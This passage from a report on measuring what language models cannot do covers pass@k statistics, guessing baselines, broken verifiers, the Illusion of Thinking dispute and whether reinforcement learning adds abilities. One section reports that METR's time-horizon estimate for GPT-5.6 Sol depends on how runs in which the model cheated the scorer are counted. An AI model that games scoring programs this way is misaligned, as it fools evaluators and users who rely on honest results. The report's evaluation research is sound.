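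| 1,000, as in the AIME, an American mathematics contest | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 25 billion, as in a logic puzzle with five houses and five attributes | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.000004% |

*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which guessing makes pass@k meaningless. One set of problems in OMEGA, a collection of computer-generated mathematics tasks, asks for probabilities, and its test set has only 30 different answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, reached a pass@k of 1 within 8,192 samples per problem, meaning that it solved every problem at least once. But someone who knew the 30 answers and picked among them at random would very probably do the same within a few hundred tries per problem. The result refutes the claim that the model never produces the right number, but it provides no evidence that the model can work out a probability.

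The best remedy for lucky guesses is a task whose answer is too large to guess, such as a full proof or a program that must handle hidden inputs. If the answer is a single number, a tester can also require correct reasoning, but someone then has to mark it.

The tester should in any case report a chance baseline for the same number of tries. Uniform guessing is often too weak a baseline, because answers aren't equally common and models learn which ones are. One way to allow for this is to mark the model's answers to each problem against the key to a different problem of the same kind. Any matches come from habits of guessing. (For tasks where software can search for solutions, the baseline is a search without the model.)

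Dragoi and colleagues propose reporting Cover@τ, which for T problems with success probabilities p₁ to p_T is

Cover@τ = (1/T) × (the number of problems with pᵢ ≥ τ).

A model that guesses blindly among 30 options has a 3.3% chance of success on every problem, so its Cover@τ is 100% for any τ up to 3.3% and zero above that. Setting τ well above chance therefore gives no credit for guessing, provided the tester draws enough samples to estimate the success probability pᵢ on each problem.

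The two measures are closely related. Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ from 0 to 1:

pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) Cover@τ dτ.

At k = 1 every threshold has the same weight, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. As k grows, the weight shifts towards thresholds near zero. At k = 1,000, 99% of it lies on thresholds below about 0.5%. Pass@1,000 therefore measures almost entirely whether a model succeeds once in a few hundred or a few thousand tries.

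### Right answers that fail

Stroebl and colleagues treat the rejection of right answers as a lesser problem, since someone who wants a correct program can draw another sample. For an inability claim it is at least as serious as false acceptance. If the verifier rejects a fraction r of right answers, the share of samples it accepts is

a = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f, so that p = (a − f) / (1 − r − f).

If r is 50% and f is zero, the true success probability is twice the observed one. If the verifier rejects every right answer the model could plausibly give to a problem, a is zero for that problem and no number of samples will reveal the ability.

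This happened on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. A model receives a description of each problem and changes the code, and its change must pass tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that its models had often failed to solve. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct solutions, for example by requiring a function name that the description never mentions. A programmer who solved all 500 problems correctly, but whose solutions to those 82 were rejected, would score at most 83.6%.

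OpenAI audited the problems on which models did badly, so the 59.4% isn't an estimate for all 500. But the audited problems are the ones people cite when they say what models can't do. If 5% of a benchmark's problems are broken and a model solves 95% of the sound ones, about half of its failures are on broken problems. Bad answer keys have the same effect. Epoch AI's June 2026 revision of its FrontierMath benchmark addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

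Broken tests can also let a model pass without showing that it can solve the problem. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the SWE-bench Verified problems during training. If a test accepts only the original programmer's solution, a model that remembers that solution will pass, even though a model that works out a different correct one will fail.

The best-known argument about false failures concerns *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in June 2025. They gave reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, four kinds of puzzle that become harder as pieces are added, and checked every move with a simulator. Accuracy on each puzzle fell to zero beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller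 one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2^n − 1 moves, and the models had to write out every move.

A reply called *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* appeared within days. Its human author, Alex Lawsen, listed the AI model Claude Opus as a co-author and later described the paper as a joke that had gone viral, but two of its objections were serious. One was that long solutions can exceed the limit on output length. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit allows the 4,095 moves needed for 12 disks but not the 8,191 needed for 13. The reply reported that models did well on 15 disks when they could write a short program that prints the moves.

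The other objection was about river-crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, these puzzles have no solution. The Apple team had included these unsolvable puzzles and marked the models as failing them, but those failures are not evidence about the models.

The output limit explains less of the failure. The Apple paper had already reported that the models wrote shorter reasoning as they neared the size at which they failed, although they were well below the limit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made illegal moves early in a river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. In July 2025, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, reran both puzzles. Models still had trouble at around eight disks when they could give the solution a few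 moves at a time, so length wasn't the whole problem. However, they solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when the test included only solvable cases.

So the river-crossing collapse was largely a mistake in the test, while the Hanoi collapse was partly real. The claim that these 2025 models couldn't reliably write out a long Hanoi solution still holds, but they could solve the puzzle if a program counts as a solution. Even the claim that holds depends on all-or-nothing marking, which can make accuracy appear to collapse as disks are added, although the model's skill at each move hasn't changed. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete 10 disks without a mistake 36% of the time and 12 disks less than 2% of the time.

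Researchers can test for such explanations in advance. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, asked 205 models to count identical items in a sequence. Where they could measure a model's counting limit, it was typically about 50 items and never more than 627. Some reasoning models had used up their output limit, so Dai and Fan raised it fourfold for 16 of them. This typically increased the counting limit by a dozen items, though in ten of the 16 repeat tests they still couldn't determine it exactly. They also asked seven model configurations to write the count in English words or as separate digits, in case the models had counted correctly but written the number wrongly. Changing the format didn't consistently raise or lower the counting limit.

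One model counted up to 89 letters when commas separated them, but only up to 19 when section signs did. Whether it can count to 50 therefore depends on which symbol separates the letters.

### Successes that one side won't accept

Sometimes people agree on what the model did and the verifier works as designed, but they disagree on whether the result should count as success. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon. A time horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, and at over 270 hours if they counted as successes. A third way of scoring those runs gave 71 hours.

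The claim that GPT-5.6 Sol completes fewer than half of the tasks that take a person 24 hours holds under the first estimate but not under the other two. METR doesn't regard the figures as robust, and its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Even with better tasks, evaluators would still have to decide how to score runs in which the model cheats.

The right rule for scoring a run in which the model cheated depends on the claim being tested. For a claim about usefulness, cheating is failure, because an employer who wants working software gets nothing from a program that only fools the scorer. For a claim that the model can't do the task, counting cheating as failure is harder to justify. The model might have done the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed, so the run is more like a refusal than a failed attempt. It may also be evidence of a different ability, since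 finding a hole in a scoring program takes some skill. It is best to close the hole and run the task again. Until then, a report should give the result under each rule.

### Does reinforcement learning give a model new abilities?

Guessing, format errors and output limits all matter in a dispute about how reasoning models get their abilities. Developers train a base model to predict text. Many then apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model samples several answers to each problem, a program marks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. The trained model does much better than the base model on a single try. Researchers disagree about whether it can solve problems that the base model can't, or is only more reliable on problems that the base model could already solve.

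The question makes sense only for a limited number of samples, since a base model would eventually produce any answer. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore compared the models at a fixed number of samples per problem, usually between 128 and 1,024. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and LLaMA-3.1-8B on six sets of mathematics problems. They also tested other models on programming and on problems with pictures.

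The trained models did better at small k, but the base models improved faster with more samples and usually overtook them when k was in the tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 at least once and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model find its existing solutions more often, but adds no new ones and loses some old ones.

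An obvious objection is that the models could have guessed some of the correct answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and Yue and colleagues drew 1,024 samples for each problem. Guessing uniformly at random 1,024 times per problem would be expected to solve about 19 of the 30 problems, as many as the trained model solved. Models don't guess uniformly, so this doesn't show that either model was guessing, but it does make the raw counts very weak evidence.

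Yue and colleagues read the models' reasoning to check whether correct answers were lucky guesses. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they took the problems that each model got right in fewer than 5% of its samples. The base model had 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one correct solution with correct reasoning. For the trained model it was 23 out of 25. On the AIME, they first removed 12 problems that the model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. The base model had solved seven of the remaining problems, but only rarely. One was ambiguous, and five of the other six had a correct chain of reasoning. The trained model had such a chain for four out of six.

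Even these checks depend on what the reader accepts. For example, Yue and colleagues print as correct a base-model solution to a problem about what 900 residents own. The model should add 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 2,024, but it uses 1,924. It then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer of 73 is right. A lenient reader might accept the solution because the method is sound, but a proof checker wouldn't.

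The programming results are harder to attribute to luck, because a guess almost never passes a full set of tests. In the stretch of about 50 problems that Yue and colleagues list, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model hadn't solved. That problem refutes a literal reading of the claim that training never adds anything, but a single such result could easily be due to chance.

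The evidence that training loses old solutions is weaker than the crossing curves suggest. Yue and colleagues also trained one 7-billion-parameter model with six different algorithms. On 821 new problems from the same source as the training problems, the base model's pass@256 was 69.1%, and the trained models scored between 67.0% and 69.7%. Three of them beat the base model by between one and five problems. The decline was clearer with longer training. Under one algorithm, pass@256 on these problems fell to 63.9% while pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3%. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) criticizes earlier studies for mostly comparing point estimates and provides a statistical test for whether two curves really cross.

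If success means solving tasks reliably, the trained models do much better. Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with five algorithms on OMEGA tasks and tested it on harder or differently built versions of those tasks. The table gives averages over five tasks, in per cent.

| Model | Pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.3 | 14.9 | 1.1 |
| GRPO | 17.9 | 22.7 | 12.0 |
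| GSPO | 18.0 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| PPO | 18.4 | 22.7 | 13.7 |
| KL-Cov | 28.3 | 33.6 | 23.3 |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 17.0 | 20.9 | 11.9 |

Before training, the model solved 1.1% of the problems at least 80% of the time. Every trained version solved more than ten times as many. The ranking of the algorithms also depends on the threshold. GRPO ties for second place at 20% and comes fourth at 80%. These figures refute the claim that the untrained model is as good as the trained ones for a user who takes the first answer, but not Yue and colleagues' claim, which was about the problems a model solves at least once in hundreds of samples.

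Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, challenged that claim more directly. They assembled GURU, a set of 92,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation and tables, and trained Qwen2.5 base models on it. On the AIME, the curves for the 7-billion-parameter models crossed at k = 64, as Yue and colleagues would predict. At 32 billion parameters, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model throughout the range tested.

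Both trained models also beat their base models across the whole range on zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house with which pet. Cheng and colleagues suggest that base models have seen few such puzzles and that training therefore has to teach the skill. In a separate experiment, training on other subjects improved mathematics, programming and science but did little for logic, simulation and tables, as one would expect if the models already had the first three skills.

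A zebra puzzle has too many possible answers for luck to explain the result, but a false failure might explain part of it. Cheng and colleagues' main comparison gives partial credit for a partly correct grid, so even a randomly filled grid should earn something. Yet five other models that had been trained with reinforcement learning, but with little or no practice on similar puzzles, scored about 1% or less. A score below the chance baseline usually means that the verifier couldn't parse the answers. If the base models had the same problem, some of their improvement came from learning the answer format. The result is still evidence against the general claim that reinforcement learning never widens what a model can solve in a given number of samples, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears.

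Several studies from 2026 support the view that format and habit explain much of the gain. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong at temperature zero before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples, and a single sample was right 23.5% of the time, far too often for guessing. This refutes the claim that the base model couldn't solve those problems. The study also found that longer training modestly improved reasoning, on top of a much larger effect of formatting.

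*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) got a similar effect without training. Starting the base model's answer with a few suitable words reproduced much of the gain from reinforcement learning, and in several cases matched it. A claim that such a base model cannot do the task therefore fails if E includes choosing the opening words. The study found no opening that worked for Llama-3.1-8B, and it covered only reinforcement learning applied directly to base models.

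A base model can also fail because it runs out of tokens before it reaches an answer. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) separates this from inability by counting a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finishes all eight of its samples and gets every one wrong. Such gains were rare, and the true number of new abilities is probably even lower, because a model with a 5% chance of success on each sample would get all eight wrong about two-thirds of the time.

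The way the training works explains both why it seldom adds abilities and how it might. In GRPO, a common algorithm, each answer in a group gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then computes the answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards + a small constant).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If every answer in the group is wrong, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With a success probability of 1% and groups of eight, this happens 92% of the time. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that models trained with ordinary GRPO even tended to stop solving problems that the base model solved only rarely, because training on the other problems had changed the model.

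Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get around this. They found problems that a model had rarely or never solved in 256 samples, trained it on a few worked solutions from a teacher, and then applied reinforcement learning, repeating the cycle three times. Across five models and three sets of mathematics problems, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This shows that a training programme that includes reinforcement learning can increase the number of problems a model solves in 256 samples. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the increase, because the model also learned from the teacher's solutions, and Yue and colleagues had already found that training on a stronger model's solutions raises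 the whole pass@k curve.

Whether reinforcement learning alone can teach a model a new behaviour may depend on how many successes are likely to occur during training. If each attempt has a one in 100,000 chance of success, about one in 12,500 groups of eight attempts will contain a success. A short training run would probably contain none, while a run with a million groups would contain about 80 and could reinforce them. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) argues similarly that "only sharpens" isn't a property of reinforcement learning in general. In its small artificial setting, the outcome depended on how many groups were expected to contain a success with the new behaviour, which can be estimated before training. The study couldn't repeat the experiment on a real pre-trained model because the one it examined didn't yet play the test game reliably enough for anyone to count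 its successes.

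## Sampling repeatedly and reading the failures

A tester holds the prompt, settings and verifier constant, draws n samples and counts the successes, c. If c is above zero, the tester can use it to estimate how likely a user is to succeed given k tries. If c is zero, the tester can still put an upper limit on the probability of success.

### From a count to pass@k

The simplest way to measure pass@k is to draw k samples and see whether any succeeds. For a single problem, this gives only a yes or a no, which can easily change between runs. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used a less noisy method in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to test Codex, a relative of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on code. They drew 200 samples for each problem and used all of them to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

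There are C(n, k) ways to choose k samples out of n. If c samples succeeded, C(n − c, k) of those choices contain only failures. The share of choices that contain at least one success is therefore

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

and this is the estimate of pass@k.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true value. If we choose any k of the n samples before drawing them, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^k. This is true of every choice, so the expected share of choices with only failures is also (1 − p)^k. The argument requires independent samples and a k no larger than n.

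Suppose that 3 of 200 samples succeed and k is 100. A random set of 100 of these samples contains only failures if all three successes are among the 100 left out. The chance of this is 100/200 × 99/199 × 98/198, or 0.123, so the estimate of pass@100 is 0.877.

Using 3/200, or 1.5%, as the value of p in 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 0.779, which is too low. The calculation is equivalent to drawing 100 times from the pool of 200 samples with replacement. Some samples come up more than once, so 100 draws include only about 79 different samples on average.

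Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut gives answers that are too low on average. Suppose p is 1.5%, so the true pass@100 is 78%. A tester who sees one success in 200 samples gets 39% from the shortcut, which is much too low, while one who sees five gets 92%, which is only a little too high. Because the low answers miss by more, the shortcut averages about 70% over many experiments. The unbiased formula gives 50% and 97% for the same two counts, and it averages 78%.

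For a single problem, neither formula gives a precise estimate. Three successes in 200 samples are compatible with a p from about 0.3% to 4.3%, and so with a pass@100 from 27% to 99%. The bias matters more when a tester averages over a whole benchmark, because random errors tend to cancel out across problems but the bias doesn't.

### What zero successes show

If every sample fails, the formula gives zero for every k up to n, which is a poor guide to what would happen with more samples. It is better to find the largest p that could plausibly have produced n failures in a row.

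The chance of n independent failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 100 failures the limit is 3%, and after 1,000 it is 0.3%. If p were above the limit, the chance of seeing at least one success in that many attempts would have been more than 95%.

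A claim about a user with many tries needs a much lower limit. Suppose the claim is that the chance of success within k tries is below 5%. This means that 1 − (1 − p)^k is below 0.05, so p must be below 1 − 0.95^(1/k). For the 95% upper limit to be that low, n must satisfy

0.05^(1/n) ≥ 0.95^(1/k), so n ≥ k × ln 0.05 / ln 0.95, or about 58k.

To make the claim with 95% confidence, the tester therefore needs about 58 failures and no successes for each try the claim allows the user. The table shows how many failures different claims require.

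| Claimed chance of success within k tries | k = 1 | k = 100 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 5 | 433 | about 43,000 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 5,841 | about 584,000 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 29,808 | about 3 million |

Critics usually make the claim in the top left corner, which takes five failures to support. A regulator worried about persistent attackers needs a claim closer to the bottom right. By the same multiplier, a tester who has seen 10,000 failures in a row can say that a user with 171 tries has less than a 5% chance of succeeding, but can't say the same about a user with 10,000 tries.

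If one of n samples succeeds, the upper limit on the success probability is about 4.7/n instead of 3/n, so the tester would have needed about 92 samples per try to support the same claim. If the verifier rejects half of all right answers, the limit on the true success probability after n failures is 6/n.

### One prompt, one setting, one model version

The limit of 3/n applies only to the distribution that the samples came from. Running a model 1,000 times at temperature zero normally produces the same output each time, so the runs count as one sample. If a company updates its model halfway through the sampling, the tester has run two smaller experiments on different models.

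The best sampling temperature can depend on the number of tries. With a 679-million-parameter version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for one try and 0.8 was best for 100. A higher temperature makes the samples more varied, which helps when only one of them has to be right. A tester who finds the best temperature for one try and then draws 100 samples with it may underestimate what a user could achieve with many tries.

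Drawing more samples from one prompt does not reduce the uncertainty about other prompts. Suppose E, the set of methods the claim permits, contains 100 prompts, one of which works half the time while the others never work. A tester who draws 584,000 samples from one of the other 99 will see only failures, which are strong evidence only about that prompt. Drawing five samples from each of the 100 prompts takes 500 samples in all and gives a 97% chance of finding the one that works.

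Testers can also draw a new random prompt for each sample. Then 3/n is an upper bound on the average success probability over the prompts they draw from. That average is informative about typical users, but it can be tiny even if one prompt works every time, and a claim about every method in E has to cover that prompt.

### Ten thousand tries

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, took repeated sampling further than most researchers had. They drew 10,000 samples per problem from models that were small even then and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one sample solved. (This is the same as pass@k averaged over the problems.)

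Pythia-160M, an open research model with only 160 million parameters, was tested on 128 competition-style mathematics problems from MATH. Its coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one sample, was 0.27% with one sample per problem and 57% with 10,000. With the same increase in samples, the coverage of Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on 140 programming problems from CodeContests. A tester who took one sample per problem would probably have reported that neither model could solve anything.

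The MATH result is weaker evidence of ability than the CodeContests result because many MATH answers are short enough to guess in 10,000 tries.

The Gemma result also shows why a benchmark average can't be used as p for each problem. If Gemma-2B had a 0.02% chance on every problem, 10,000 samples would solve about 86% of them. It solved ten problems, or 7.1%. Its successes must have come from a few problems where p was well above the average, while p was probably below 0.03% on most of the others.

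None of the eight Pythia models, which had up to 12 billion parameters, solved a single CodeContests problem. Brown and colleagues suspect this is because Pythia's training data contained less code. Each model failed all 1.4 million attempts, 10,000 on each of 140 problems. By the 3/n rule, p was below 0.03% on every problem, and its average over all 140 was below about two in a million. These failures are strong evidence that the Pythia models couldn't solve the problems under the conditions of the test, but those conditions were fairly narrow. Every attempt at a problem used the same prompt and settings, and solutions couldn't exceed 1,024 tokens. The software also chose each token from only the most likely options, which together made up 95% of the probability, and this alone could have made p exactly zero.

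Some of the gains on harder tasks were useful in practice. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, using software to search and edit files, fixed 15.9% of the bugs in SWE-bench Lite in one attempt and 56% in 250 attempts. The best system at the time fixed 43% in one attempt. Each attempt cost $0.0072 with the DeepSeek model and $0.17 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At those prices, 584,000 attempts at one bug would cost about $4,200 with DeepSeek and $99,000 with Claude, and would support a claim about only that bug.

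Brown and colleagues tested MATH problems both with and without the answer key to recognise right answers. With the key, coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. Without it, they tried three ways of choosing one answer from the samples: the most common answer, the answer that a separate scoring model rated highest, and a vote weighted by those ratings. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

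Voting stops improving because it picks the most common answer, even when that answer is wrong. If a model gives the right answer 1% of the time and a particular wrong answer 30% of the time, more samples make the wrong answer more certain to win. So whether "Llama-3-8B-Instruct can't solve this problem" is true could depend on whether a user with 10,000 tries chooses among the answers with an answer key or by a vote.

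### Why read failures that a program has already marked?

The best reason to read the failures is that the answer key may be wrong. Brown and colleagues tested Llama-3-70B-Instruct on 128 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the model solved 127 of them at least once. It failed the remaining one 10,000 times in a row. That problem asks for the average loss per race of a man who loses $5 on one horse race, wins $11 on the next, and then loses 1.5 times what he has just won. The answer key wrongly takes 1.5 times $11 to be $15 instead of $16.50, so it gives the average loss as $3 instead of $3.50.

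The 3/n rule still correctly puts the model's chance of answering $3 below 0.03%, but $3 is the wrong answer. The smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct matched the key on this problem in at least three samples, so comparing the scores would have suggested that the weaker model had an ability that the stronger one lacked. A tester who read a handful of the 10,000 failures would probably have noticed the mistake in the key.

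Reading the failures is a good way to find mistakes like this one, which affect nearly every answer to a problem, but it is less useful for finding occasional mistakes. By the same 3/n rule, a tester who reads 300 randomly chosen failures and finds none that deserved to pass can say that fewer than 1% did. But 1% of 10,000 failures is 100 successes, which is far too many to support a claim that p is below 0.03%.

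For such claims, the verifier itself must be tested. Brown and colleagues ran the solutions that CodeContests lists as correct through the benchmark's own tests. Of 122 problems with Python solutions, 35 had at least one listed solution that failed. Some of those problems allow several correct outputs, but the tests accept only one. In SWE-bench Lite, 34 of the 300 problems had tests that could pass a program on one run and fail it on the next. Brown and colleagues ran these tests 11 times on each solution and took the majority result. Otherwise, some of the 250 attempts might have passed only by chance.

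### Sampling until something works

A fixed number of samples wastes effort on easy problems and may be too small for hard ones. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a method they called PassUntil. They sampled until they had r successes, usually one or two, and estimated the success rate p as r/K, where K is the number of samples taken. They stopped after 10,000 or 100,000 samples if they hadn't reached r successes.

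"Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation" examines the common claim that small models can't do certain tasks at all and larger ones suddenly can. The study trained models of nearly the same design, with between 30 million and 2.4 billion parameters. An ordinary test would have scored the smallest ones at zero on several tasks. PassUntil, the paper's method of sampling answers until one passes, found success rates of around one in 100,000, and these rates rose steadily with model size. On one programming problem, the estimated success rate was 0.06% for the model with 500 million parameters, 0.19% at 900 million and 0.81% at 1.5 billion.

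The steady rise in the success rate is hard to dismiss as luck, even though a rate of one in 100,000 is too low to be useful for writing programs. Hu and colleagues also removed questions that a model could get right by accident. In one task, a model had to name a film from a row of emojis, and any output that contained the title counted as correct. Models sometimes produced titles that are ordinary words, such as *It*, by chance, and large models did no better on these than small ones. PassUntil is also unsuitable for multiple-choice questions, because a model can guess the right answer.

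On three of eight tasks in which a model has to copy an unusual pattern from examples, one or both of the two smallest models still had no successes after 100,000 samples, which puts the upper limit on p at 0.003% for each question. The sudden jump in ability had mostly come from taking too few samples, but sampling alone couldn't show whether the remaining zeros had the same cause.

Hu and colleagues prove that r/K is the value of p that makes the result most likely, but it is too high on average, especially when r = 1, because an early success then produces a very large estimate. If p is 1%, the average estimate is about 4.7% with r = 1 and 1.9% with r = 2. With r = 2, using (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead removes the bias. A single real success is still enough to show that p was above zero.

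### Answers the model may know but doesn't give

A long run of failures is evidence that p is small, which is enough to support many inability claims. People often want to conclude more, for example that the model doesn't know a fact. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that this conclusion is sometimes wrong.

Three models, with between 7 and 9 billion parameters, answered roughly 1,700 questions on who someone married, who wrote a book, which company made a product or which label released a record. Each model gave 1,000 sampled answers per question at a temperature of one, and another language model marked them. Every answer was wrong on 56% of the questions.

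Gekhman and colleagues then examined the models' hidden states, the long lists of numbers a language model computes while it processes text. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the hidden state for a question and a proposed answer and estimates whether the answer is right. They used separate questions for training so that the probe couldn't learn the test answers directly. For each test question, they added the true answer to the sampled answers if it was missing, and had the probe rank them all.

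On 9% of all the questions, the model failed all 1,000 times but the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one. These were about one in six of the questions on which the model always failed. Under a stricter definition, which also required the model to give the true answer a probability below 1%, the figure was 7.2%.

One of the questions was which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples. The probe scored "Volvo Buses" at 0.465 and no wrong answer above 0.065. (The model did sometimes answer "Volvo", which the marker accepted, so this isn't one of the 9%.)

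The probe may not have been reading the model's knowledge of the fact. A random ranking of one true answer and m wrong ones puts the true answer first with probability 1/(m + 1), which is 20% with four wrong answers, as in the Volvo example. Ranking the true answer first is much stronger evidence when a question has hundreds of wrong candidates. The probe might also have learned to recognise real authors or companies among invented ones, which would favour the true answer even if the model did not associate it with this question. One way to check would be to take the right answer from another question of the same kind, add it to the candidates, and count how often the probe ranks it first. Gekhman and colleagues warn that one marking error can change whether a question counts as fully known.

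If the finding is right, it doesn't contradict the 3/n rule, because p is still below 0.3% for that prompt after 1,000 failures. But a small p doesn't show that the fact isn't stored in the model. Whether a stored fact refutes an inability claim depends on E. A user with access to the hidden states, a trained probe and a list of 200 bus manufacturers could score the whole list and take the top one, but a probe is no use to someone who can only read the model's outputs.

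Without such a list, the benefit is small. The models answered 21.2% of the questions correctly when they always picked the most likely token. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 23.7%. The score would have been 32.0% if the true answer had always been on the list.

For a short answer, a tester who can see the token probabilities doesn't have to sample, because the probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This can detect a chance of one in a billion in a single run. But it gives only a lower limit on p, since a question may have several right answers and, as Hu and colleagues point out, a model can build the same text from different tokens. A high value is therefore enough to refute a claim of inability, but the model may still be able to do the task if the value is low.

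Newer studies suggest that other methods can bring out some of these answers. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) compared pass@k on factual questions with a model's reasoning switched on and off. It reports that reasoning raised pass@k for every model and set of questions, and that the gap often widened with more samples. A model's failures with reasoning off are therefore weak evidence about what it can do with reasoning on. Prompt wording had a smaller effect in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), where asking GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, to think step by step improved its recall by a little over one percentage point. The same request made three models worse at MATH, so a prompt that helps a model show one ability may hide another.

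The problem doesn't seem to disappear in larger models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) examined 13 models and estimates that the strongest store over 95% of the facts in a benchmark based on Wikipedia, and that most of their remaining errors are failures to recall stored facts. Further training can help. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning turned rare correct answers into reliable ones without teaching the models new facts, but only if the right answer occasionally appeared during training.

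## Extrapolating beyond the samples taken

A tester who can draw only 1,000 samples per problem may need to know how many problems the model would solve with a million. The unbiased formula for pass@k works only when k is no larger than the number of samples, so extending the pass@k curve further requires an assumption about the problems the model hasn't solved yet. That assumption determines whether the extended curve eventually reaches 100% or levels off below it, and the tester usually can't check it from the samples.

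### Why the curve can climb for so long

On a single problem, the chance that all k samples fail shrinks exponentially as k grows, but the average of that chance over a benchmark can shrink much more slowly. Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per problem and found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate often fell only as a power of k. Once a model has solved most of the problems, this quantity nearly equals the average failure rate. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* how both patterns can hold at once.

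Consider a benchmark of three problems. The table gives the chance that the model fails all k times.

| Success probability | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| Average | 75% | 42% | 12% |

Each row falls close to zero once k is well above 1/p, but by then a harder problem accounts for most of the average. With only three problems, the slow decline soon ends, and the average is about 0.002% at k = 10,000. The slow decline can continue on a benchmark with many problems of increasing difficulty.

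Let f(p) be the density of problems at success probability p. The average failure rate is then the integral of (1 − p)^k f(p) over all values of p. When k is large, only very small values of p contribute, and for those (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). Suppose that near zero the density behaves like C p^(b−1), for some positive constants C and b. Substituting u = kp gives

average failure rate ≈ ∫ e^(−kp) C p^(b−1) dp = C k^(−b) ∫ e^(−u) u^(b−1) du = C Γ(b) k^(−b).

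The last integral, Γ(b), doesn't depend on k, so the failure rate falls as k^(−b). If b is 1, the density is flat near zero, and taking ten times as many samples cuts the failure rate to a tenth. If b is smaller, more problems have success rates near zero, and the same reduction takes 100 times as many samples at b = 0.5 and 100,000 times as many at b = 0.2.

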